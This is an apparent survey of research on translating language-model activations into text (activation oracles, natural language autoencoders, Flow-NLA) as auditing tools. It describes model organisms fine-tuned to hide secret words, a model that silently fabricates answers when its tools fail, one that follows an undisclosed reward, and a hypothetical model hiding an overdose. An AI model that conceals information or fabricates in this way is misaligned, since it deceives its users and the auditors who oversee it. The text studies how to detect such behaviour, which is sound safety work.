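SelfIE was tested on a text-based game in which the state of every object was known. The model had to choose between two possible states for an object, so guessing would be right about half the time. It was right 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, which is about as often as a simple classifier trained on 100 examples.

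Even a correct answer can be misleading. Suppose the copied state represents France and the second prompt is "The capital of X is". The model will write "Paris" even if the copied state did not represent Paris. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information, so the method shows only what a model can work out from a state, which may be more than the state contained.

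The model may also ignore the activation. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, cite evidence that familiar word associations can override it. Their method, Concept Lens, generates candidate phrases, computes a vector for each one and ranks the phrases by how well their vectors match the activation. They tested it on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, such as thinking of a black hole before answering "event horizon". The best version ranked the right phrase in the top ten for 54.5% of prompts on average. Most failures occurred because the right phrase was not among the candidates. When the researchers added it, the method ranked it in the top ten for at least 80% of prompts on every model.

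### Training on questions with known answers

A model's input normally consists of token vectors, which look quite different from middle-layer activations. An unmodified model hasn't been trained on such input, so training it to describe activations should help. But training examples are hard to find, because nobody has a list of activations with their correct descriptions.

In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt solved this with LatentQA, which uses prompts that determine the answer in advance. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, a language model writes an instruction that gives the activations a known property, along with questions and answers about that property. For example, the instruction may tell a chatbot to talk like a pirate. The researchers collect activations from the conversation and train a second model to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"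 Some of the activations come only from the conversation after the instruction, so the second model has to detect the instruction's effect on later states.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models of this kind on a wider range of tasks and tested them on problems unlike those in training. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model whose activations it interprets. Its prompt contains a layer number, a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and a question. For three activations from a film review, the prompt might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"

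After the oracle's second layer, each activation $v_i$ is added to the state $h_i$ at its placeholder, rescaled to the same length as that state:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Suppose the state at the placeholder is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the activation is (0, 20). Rescaling the activation to length 5 gives (0, 5), and adding that to the state gives (3, 9). Rescaling lets the oracle accept activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without separate adjustment for each. LatentQA replaced the placeholder's state instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement at the same layer, the states at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

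The training set has about a million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA questions | 64,000 | Answer questions about a chatbot's instructions |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes or no, for example on whether a statement is true |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the tokens just before or just after the activations |

Half of the third task is a form of inversion, because the oracle has to recover earlier text. The task needs no labels, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like. Training on it also seems to help with verbalization. In a comparison with 400,000 examples in total, a mixture that was 60% context prediction did better on most tests than one made up only of questions and classification.

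The main tests used model organisms, which are models given a secret or a flaw so that researchers can score attempts to find it. In one set, twenty copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B each hint at a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never say it. Karvonen and colleagues took activations while a user demanded the word and the model refused, then asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It could not have succeeded by inversion, because the prompts did not contain the word and the oracle had trained only on the original Gemma.

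Another test used models fine-tuned on the biographies of 100 fictional people. Given only activations from the sentence "My name is Maria Silva", the oracle had to name her favourite food or sport. Oracles for three open models averaged about 14%, compared with 5% for the same models without oracle training, and one for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles therefore recovered some information that was not in the text, but missed most of it. Their errors may partly come from the fine-tuned models, which answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

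An oracle can also describe the difference between two models' activations. Karvonen and colleagues gave a fine-tuned model and the original model the same request for a joke, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. An auditing program could typically identify the subject of the fine-tuning from the oracle's description, such as financial advice, but not the fact that the advice was bad.

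Oracles have two weaknesses that better training data would not fully fix. The auditor has to think of the right question, and the oracle can guess an answer from the question itself. For example, an oracle asked whether a model believes a user is Russian can give a plausible answer without using the activation.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) removes the need for both the questions and the known answers. Its natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt activation will be further from the original, and this difference provides a training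 signal even though nobody knows what the activation means.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer's prompt is an instruction to describe a vector, and the activation replaces one token's vector in that prompt. The verbalizer then generates a description a few short paragraphs long. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. It takes this description as input, and a final learned layer converts its last hidden state into an estimate of the activation.

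Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation $h$ and the rebuilt one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the verbalizer's description and $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate. To make the result easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$. The result is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

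$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

A toy example has two activations, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Their average is (0.7, 0.1), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. Suppose the reconstructor turns the two descriptions into (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, −0.2). The squared errors are 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.15, so the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. An FVE of 1 means the reconstructions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the average every time.

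FVE measures only the distance between vectors, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true. FVE is also a poor way to compare NLAs for different models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, but did best on four of five tests of how much its descriptions revealed.

### Training the two models together

A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when it first receives an activation in place of a token, so training starts with a warm-up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut passages off at random points and save the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each cut-off passage and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from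 the list. After this stage, the FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4.

The lists are one model's guesses, based on the text, about what another model represents internally. A verbalizer trained only up to this stage would have learned to imitate a well-informed observer. The next stage, reinforcement learning, determines whether its descriptions contain any more information about the activation.

For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. Descriptions that lead to smaller errors earn higher rewards. If three descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely. The reconstructor also trains on these descriptions to bring its estimates closer to the original activation. With enough training, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rises to between 0.6 and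 0.8.

This reward does not require the description to be readable. In early experiments without the warm-up, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. The warm-up and a penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's initial behaviour keep the descriptions in ordinary language, and the researchers found little evidence of hidden codes. The verbalizer could also get a high reward by copying out the input. It sometimes quotes parts of it, but it cannot copy all of it because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the training passages are longer.

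The method requires a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Reading activations is also slow, because the verbalizer writes up to about 500 tokens for each one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

On five tests where an activation's content was predictable, such as a user's occupation, the descriptions became more informative as the FVE rose. Some gains were small. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on a classification test during reinforcement learning. A language model that read the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests help track an NLA's progress but provide little evidence about whether it reveals anything beyond the input.

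### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

The reconstructor allows another kind of test. If a description captures what the model is using, editing it and converting the edited text back into a vector should change the model's behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference,

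$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}})$$

They then added this difference to the model's real activation $h$ at the line break, with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

Suppose the original description gives the reconstruction (0.6, 0.2) and the edited one gives (0.3, 0.6). The difference is (−0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. If the real activation is (0.8, 0.6), with length 1, then a strength of 0.5 moves it to (0.5, 1.0). The reconstruction (0.6, 0.2) is not close to the real activation, but any error the two reconstructions share cancels out in the subtraction.

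At steering strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the model's planning. The NLA for Opus may therefore have been reading the wrong layer for this purpose.

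The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may simply have made the model more likely to say that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of one token in the formula, then steered the model with the resulting difference vector. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect.

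This result is better evidence that the description captured something that influenced the model's choice. However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model. Both experiments also test only the edited words. The description of the couplet included lines of verse that were not in the prompt, and a successful edit to "rabbit" doesn't confirm them.

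### Finding a hidden word

Secret-word models provide a test where the answer is known but does not appear in the text. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, fine-tuned four open models to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow", producing twelve secret-word models. They read these models' activations with the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for the four original models, without training the NLAs further.

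Across the twelve models, the descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. Torrielli and colleagues also compared the three versions of each original model on the same text, which contained none of the three words. The descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Only the fine-tuning differed, so the NLA must have got the word from the activations.

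This is some of the clearest evidence that NLAs can do more than recover the input, but the test is easier than a real audit because the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor would see that word among many others, and at most positions would not see it at all.

An auditor's results also depend on which token positions they read. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple program to rank positions based on the layout of the chat, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message or to the markers between turns. They counted a transcript as a success if at least one of the descriptions read was relevant. On the secret-word models, reading the top-ranked 5% of positions achieved 96% of the success rate of reading every position, compared with 59% for a random 5%.

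In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had the NLA describe the difference. They first checked that the descriptions respond sensibly to arithmetic on activations. For analogies such as "king − man + woman", the descriptions included the expected word 80% to 87% of the time at the most informative position, and almost never included the subtracted one.

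With twenty secret words per model, descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most of the fine-tuned models. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so an auditor wouldn't need a clever prompt. There were some false alarms, with "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" also appearing in the NLAs' descriptions for models with other secrets.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then continued the reinforcement learning on these differences, with a bonus for naming the secret word. The share of descriptions that named secret words left out of this training rose from 9.2% to 35.8% with the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 5.9% to 10.0% with the one for Gemma-3-12B.

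Reusing an NLA works only if fine-tuning has not changed the model too much. Reconstruction was about as good for most of the lightly fine-tuned models as for the originals, although it was noticeably worse for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Reconstruction failed on a version of Qwen retrained on trillions of tokens, mostly code.

Other methods outperform NLAs on some tasks. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also had an auditing program identify what three fine-tuned models had learned, such as giving bad medical advice, and graded its conclusions from 1 to 5. The program averaged 2.67 with an NLA's descriptions, 3.18 with an activation oracle's, and 3.55 with a training-free method that combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering. A program that could only chat with the models scored 1.80. The NLA's descriptions tended to open with the text's genre and format, which the program often mistook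 for the main finding.

### Latent knowledge, hints and fabrication

Secret-word tests are artificial. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) introduces three tests that are closer to an auditor's work, using NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

The first test covers latent knowledge, which is what a model has picked up but can't or won't report. Bazzani and Mossing chose three facts about a text's author that might help a model predict the next word: a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They removed texts that gave the answer away. They then asked Qwen3-8B for each fact in 32 wordings, giving it either the text or NLA descriptions of activations from a few points in the text.

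For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text. Its activations evidently contain information about the author that it doesn't use well when asked directly. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better from the text alone, so a capable enough model can get this information by reading the text. The NLA would therefore add little on these questions for an auditor with access to a stronger model.

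The second test is whether the NLA's descriptions help explain why a model made a mistake. Qwen was given 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square marking one option. The square marked the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. If Qwen chose the marked option on the last question but answered correctly without the square, the square had misled it. If it gave the same wrong answer both times, the square made no difference. A language model acting as judge used the NLA's description of the activation at the last square to estimate the probability that the square had influenced Qwen's answer.

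The test used 438 cases where the hint mattered and 438 where it didn't, matched for difficulty. The score is the chance that the judge gives a higher probability to a random case of the first kind than to a random case of the second, so guessing scores 0.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar quiz, but asked only whether the square marked correct answers, which is a fact about the text. In this version, the judge has to predict what the model would have done under different conditions, which can't be read from the text.

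The third test is for silent fabrication, where a model makes up an answer without saying so. Qwen had to look up a fact, a citation or the status of a task, but the tool it needed was broken. Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases where Qwen reliably fabricated an answer silently. They then checked whether descriptions of activations from the made-up part suggested that the model represented the answer as made up, with phrases such as "mock license records". Honest transcripts triggered this check only about 1% of the time, but the results varied so much between training runs that they did not use the test to rank versions of the NLA.

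### Changing what an NLA reads and what it is rewarded for

A standard NLA reads one layer, but the information an auditor wants may be easier to read from another. For six of the secret-word models, the standard NLA named the word more often when Bazzani and Mossing gave it an activation from an earlier layer than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on.

They therefore built a version that receives activations from 28 layers, 8 to 35, but has to rebuild only the one from layer 24. It was better than the standard NLA at finding those six words and at detecting concepts that the researchers had inserted at layer 12, and it did about as well or better on the other tests. Giving it a learned summary of the activations at earlier tokens also helped it identify when a book was written, but had little effect on other tasks.

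To reduce false statements, Claude Opus 4.8 also graded each description against the text and several possible continuations during the last 50 rounds of training. This grade accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate, but the NLA became worse at detecting inserted concepts.

When Bazzani and Mossing applied this reward throughout training, the NLA's descriptions became vague. For a test passage about a Korean language programme at Cornell, the standard NLA wrongly placed the programme at Berkeley and at Loyola University in Chicago. The version trained with the reward throughout described an "academic event" in a "likely university setting", which is correct but much less useful. Applying the reward only briefly mostly avoided this vagueness.

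The grader could check only claims about the text and was instructed not to score statements about the model's inner state. Better accuracy on claims about the text is therefore only indirect evidence that statements about the inner state, which matter most to an auditor, also became more accurate.

To make long transcripts cheaper to read, Bazzani and Mossing also tried averaging the activations over a window of $w$ tokens, after rescaling each to the same length:

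$$\bar{h}^{(w)}(t) = \frac{1}{w} \sum_{i=0}^{w-1} \frac{h(t-i)}{\lVert h(t-i) \rVert}$$

Averaging activations over a window of 16 tokens produces one description instead of 16. A signal present at all 16 positions keeps its full size, but details that differ from token to token partly cancel out, and a signal at only one position shrinks to a sixteenth of its size.

In the tests, the secret word was mostly readable at the start of the model's reply, and recovery fell steadily as the window grew. Signs of fabrication were spread fairly evenly over the made-up text, so averaging made them easier to detect until the window extended beyond that text, and then detection fell. An auditor would therefore need some idea of how widely a signal is spread before choosing a window. Training an NLA on averaged activations as well as single ones reduced the drop in secret-word recovery in wide windows,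 but the best window still depended on the task.

### Why longer training can make an NLA less useful

Bazzani and Mossing followed twelve training runs for 500 rounds each. In the first 100 rounds, scores rose sharply on every test. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the other results diverged.

| What the descriptions had to reveal | Change after round 100 |
|---|---|
| A secret word | Improved for most of training |
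| A concept inserted into the activations | Improved for most of training |
| Whether a hint influenced an answer | Little change |
| A blogger's age | Little change |
| When a book was written | Declined |
| A plausible method for solving a maths problem | Declined |

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that where results stayed flat, the activations may contain little more to find. Even Opus 4.8 was much worse at judging a blogger's age than at judging the other two facts about authors. For hints, they cite another experiment in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

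The declines need a different explanation, because the same NLAs had revealed more of this information earlier in training. Descriptions in these experiments were limited to 150 tokens, and the reward depends only on how accurately the reconstructor recovers the activation. Suppose a description has room for one more phrase, and quoting the last few words of the text would raise the FVE by 0.03, while mentioning that the prose is from the eighteenth century would raise it by 0.01. Training would favour the quotation, even though an auditor already has the text and would learn more from the date.

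Bazzani and Mossing also trained a reconstructor to rebuild activations from just the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They then built an NLA that reads 12 neighbouring activations at once, which reached an FVE of about 0.8. Its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. It did about as well as the standard NLA on most tests, so copying had not yet made it noticeably less useful. But much of a high FVE can come from repeating the input, so a rising FVE is weak evidence that an NLA is getting better at describing what the model has worked out.

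## Whether the descriptions are true

Suppose a reader receives the hidden state at "50" in the Okafor sentence and answers that the model considers the dose too high. The answer could be right for reasons unrelated to the model's judgement. The reader may have recovered the words "raise the morning dose to 50" and inferred on its own that this sounds dangerous. It may also have guessed, since the auditor's question, "Does the model think the dose is too high?", suggests an answer. The auditor learns what the model has worked out only if the reader found the judgement in the hidden state.

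Researchers can separate these possibilities by taking away one source of information at a time.

| Where a right answer may come from | Control |
|---|---|
| The wording of the question | Ask the same question with no activation |
| The input text | Give a model the text and the question but no activation, or compare states that different models compute from the same text |
| The reader's own knowledge | Teach a fact to the reader or to the observed model, but not to both |

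### Answering from the text

Text inversion means recovering the text near an activation and answering from that. Activation oracles are especially open to the objection that they do this, because most of their training examples ask for the tokens just before or after an activation. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda raised the objection in 2026 after trying oracles on safety tasks. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026), Jakkli and colleagues also found that about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check, and they called for a baseline without activations.

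*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) ran several of these controls on Patchscopes and on a reader trained with LatentQA. The paper calls information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. It started with a test from earlier papers, in which a reader gets activations from a text that mentions, say, the United States, and has to name the country's currency. With Llama-3.1-8B, the trained reader averaged 64% over six kinds of question, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. The same Llama model also scored 64% when given the text instead of activations. With another model, Ministral-8B, reading the text beat both methods. High scores on this test therefore can't show that a reader has learned anything about the observed model.

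Next, they trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, and gave only the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy averaged 64% again. Reconstructing the text would therefore be enough to explain the trained reader's whole score, though this doesn't prove that the reader works that way.

To test whether readers can report facts that are not in the text, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on three versions of biographies of invented people. In the first, each person's name gave a clue to their nationality and tastes. In the second, these attributes were shuffled among the people, and in the third, both the names and the attributes were made up. The trained reader named the right country for 72% of questions in the first version, 3% in the second and none in the third, where neither method answered any question correctly on any of six attributes.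 With the shuffled biographies, the readers' answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the observed model had learned, so the readers were mostly guessing from the names.

They then reversed the set-up by training the reader, instead of the observed model, on the invented facts. A faithful reader should have scored zero, because the observed model's activations could not contain those facts. The trained reader still gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, so it was attributing facts from its own training to the observed model.

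Readers are probably better than the zero scores suggest. In a related test with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a simple classifier trained on the activations got only 18% to 38% right, so the facts may have been hard to extract by any method. Activation oracles have since named some attributes of this kind correctly. The secret-word test that Torrielli and colleagues ran with NLAs is still the clearest evidence that readers can obtain privileged information, because neither text inversion nor a lucky guess can explain its result.

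### Which claims in a description tend to be true

NLAs receive no question, so the auditor can't give away the answer in one. But some of what they write is made up, such as the lines of verse in the rhyming experiment.

To study these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and check them against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, such as names and quotations. The false claims were usually related to the subject. For example, the NLA's description of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the annals of the Joseon dynasty.

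In descriptions decoded from the activations at the last ten tokens of a text, claims that had already appeared at earlier tokens were also more likely to be true. But neighbouring activations have much in common, so ten descriptions that agree are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be. An error caused by something the activations share could also recur.

In a third test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time from a description and measured how much worse the reconstructed activation became. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. The results for individual texts were so noisy that the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

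All three tests cover claims about the input text, which an auditor can check by reading that text. Nobody knows whether the same patterns hold for claims about what the model is thinking. A repeated statement that the model is hiding something may deserve more attention than one that appears once, but the evidence for this is indirect.

The error rate for checkable claims is high. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the sentence was about someone's real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy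 Ellzell".

This measure is strict because it counts a claim as unsupported unless the text states or implies it. A correct statement about what the model predicts next could therefore count as an error. Many descriptions were useful despite their errors. Given only the description, a language model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

Lek and colleagues also trained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the error rate stayed roughly flat for Claude models. The difference may come from the models or from how each group scored claims, but better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more accurate in either case.

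### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction score shouldn't be expected to show that a description is true. The reconstructor only needs a description that picks out the right activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does in the model. They give the example of a description that mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to locate the activation, the statement about softening bad news could be false or missing without affecting the score.

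A small example shows how a false description can even raise the score. Suppose the activation at "50" is (0.8, 0.6) and the model is in fact checking whether the dose is safe. The reconstructor turns three descriptions into these vectors:

| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital order that has just given a dose | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.04 |
| The same, and the model is checking whether the dose is safe | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.01 |
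| The same, and the model is planning to hide an overdose | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.01 |

The last description is false, but it earns the same reward as the true one and more than the one that makes no claim about the model's purpose. The claim about hiding an overdose raises the reward because it is close in meaning to a safety check, so it moves the rebuilt vector in roughly the right direction. An auditor who trusted the reconstruction score would have no reason to prefer the true description, and might accuse the model of deception.

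Šekrst and Geld see the same pattern in the deletion experiment. Related false claims helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones, as expected if the score measures closeness in meaning. If it depended on truth, all false claims should have been equally useless. True claims helped most because they are, on average, the closest in meaning.

This argument shows that a high FVE is no evidence that descriptions of a model's purposes are true, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. It doesn't follow that such descriptions are usually false.

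### Testing a description by changing the model

Šekrst and Geld prefer to test a claim about a hidden state by changing that state. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model appeared to represent Texas internally before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had not been using the Texas representation to reach its answer, the replacement would probably not have produced "Sacramento".

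Some NLA descriptions have passed tests of this kind, which is the best reply to Šekrst and Geld. In the reward experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description led Claude Opus 4.6 to choose odd numbers more often.

Šekrst and Geld accept this but think it shows less than it seems to. The steering vector encodes the meaning of the edit, so the model may react much as it would if told in a prompt that even numbers are penalized. The result doesn't establish whether the original state was a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. This is a fair reason to be careful with the word "belief", though an auditor who mainly wants to predict what the model will do may not need to know which it was.

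They also suggest a routine check based on such edits. In the dose example, an auditor could change "planning to hide an overdose" to "planning to report an overdose" and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt vector barely changes, the reconstruction score never supported the claim. If it does change, the auditor can add the difference between the two rebuilt vectors to the model's state and see whether the model starts to warn the nurse.

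Even a warning would not prove that the model had been planning to hide anything, because the added vector might make any model more likely to warn people. The auditor could apply the same vector to a state whose description mentions no such plan. If it produces warnings just as often there, the test provides little evidence about the original claim. The auditor could also change the situation instead of the activations. A model hiding an overdose might behave differently when told that a doctor will check every dose, while a model checking for safety should behave the same.

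Šekrst and Geld want developers to mark a claim as a hypothesis, and list it separately from the words that identify the state, until it has passed such a test. They also want developers to publish the error rate for checkable claims with every description, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that can't be checked. They worry most about cases where testing is hard, such as the hidden aims of a deployed model. Researchers don't know the right answer in those cases, as they do when they have planted a secret themselves.

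### Modelling a range of possible activations

Lek and colleagues tried to reduce confabulation by changing the reconstructor's task. In a standard NLA, the reconstructor produces one vector, and the reward depends on how far that vector is from the activation. They show that true information can have no effect on this reward.

Suppose that an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and that it is actually (1, 0). The description "horizontal" is true and rules out half of the possibilities, but the reconstructor must still output one vector of length 1. If it outputs (1, 0), the squared error is 0 when the activation is (1, 0) and 4 when it is (−1, 0), for an average of 2. The average error is also 2 with no description, so the true description does not reduce it.

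In general, for activations and reconstructions of length 1, the lowest average error the reconstructor can achieve with a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit the description. For "horizontal", the two remaining possibilities cancel out, so $\mu(z)$ is zero.

A description that states only what the activation supports may therefore receive little reward, while an invented detail is rewarded whenever it brings the reconstruction closer to the original activation. For example, "Tracy Ellzell" may produce a vector closer to the one for "Grizzell" than "an unusual surname" would. Lek and colleagues do not prove that this is why NLAs invent names, but the explanation is consistent with the rise in unsupported claims during training.

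Their alternative, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor learn the whole range of activations that fit a description. It does this by removing noise. The researchers mix the activation $h$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get

$$x_t = a_t h + b_t \epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$$

and the reconstructor has to separate the two again, using both the noisy vector and the description. The verbalizer earns more when its description makes this easier, added up over many levels of noise.

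In the example with four directions, suppose that equal parts of signal and noise produce the vector (0.5, 0.5). This vector is as close to (0, 1) as to the true direction, (1, 0), so the best estimate from the vector alone lies between them, at about (0.30, 0.30), with a squared error of 0.58. The description "horizontal" rules out (0, 1), which moves the best estimate to about (0.61, 0) and reduces the error to 0.15, so the verbalizer now gets credit for a true but incomplete description.

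The table compares the two methods on the same three models. Accuracy is the share of questions about properties of the source text, such as its topic or tense, that another language model could answer from the description alone. Writing defects include contradictions, repetition and unclear wording.

| Model | Method | Accuracy (%) | Unsupported or contradicted claims (%) | Writing defects per description |
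|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7 | 83.7 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 71.9 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2 | 77.8 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 60.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5 | 81.3 | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 72.8 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as informative as the standard ones and contained fewer unsupported claims. On a separate test of predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, Flow-NLA did slightly better than the standard method on Gemma and slightly worse on the other two models.

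Most claims were still unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly prevented the rise in errors that standard training causes, keeping the error rate near or below its level at the end of the warm-up. Most of the confabulation must therefore have been present before reinforcement learning began. Lek and colleagues also used a single language model to judge the claims, and they caution that other differences between the training set-ups may account for part of the improvement. The new reward still depends only on predicting the activation, so a false claim about the model's purpose can be rewarded.

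### Whether an oracle knows when it is right

An auditor could tolerate many wrong answers if they came with reliable warnings. Torrielli and colleagues tested five ways of getting a confidence score from an activation oracle. They used four oracles for Qwen and Gemma models with 8 billion to 27 billion parameters, and had each oracle identify which of 20 secret words a model was hiding. Without activations, the oracle's input would be identical for all 20 words, so no method could be right more than 5% of the time.

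A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one. Guessing would make that chance 0.5. The ranges cover the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence score | Correct answers (%) | Gap between confidence and accuracy (points) | Chance of ranking a correct answer higher |
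|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22 to 43 | 56 to 78 | 0.40 to 0.53 |
| Probability the oracle gives to its answer | 22 to 43 | 4 to 26 | 0.67 to 0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" confidence | 22 to 43 | 7 to 43 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22 to 43 | 6 to 18 | 0.72 to 0.89 |
| Relative scores for a list of the 20 words | 53 to 65 | 8 to 13 | 0.92 to 0.96 |

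An oracle's written confidence is useless for judging whether its answer is correct. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the largest Qwen oracle wrote higher confidence scores on average when it was wrong. Agreement between repeated answers is a much better guide. In two examples where that Qwen oracle wrote 100% confidence, agreement was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one.

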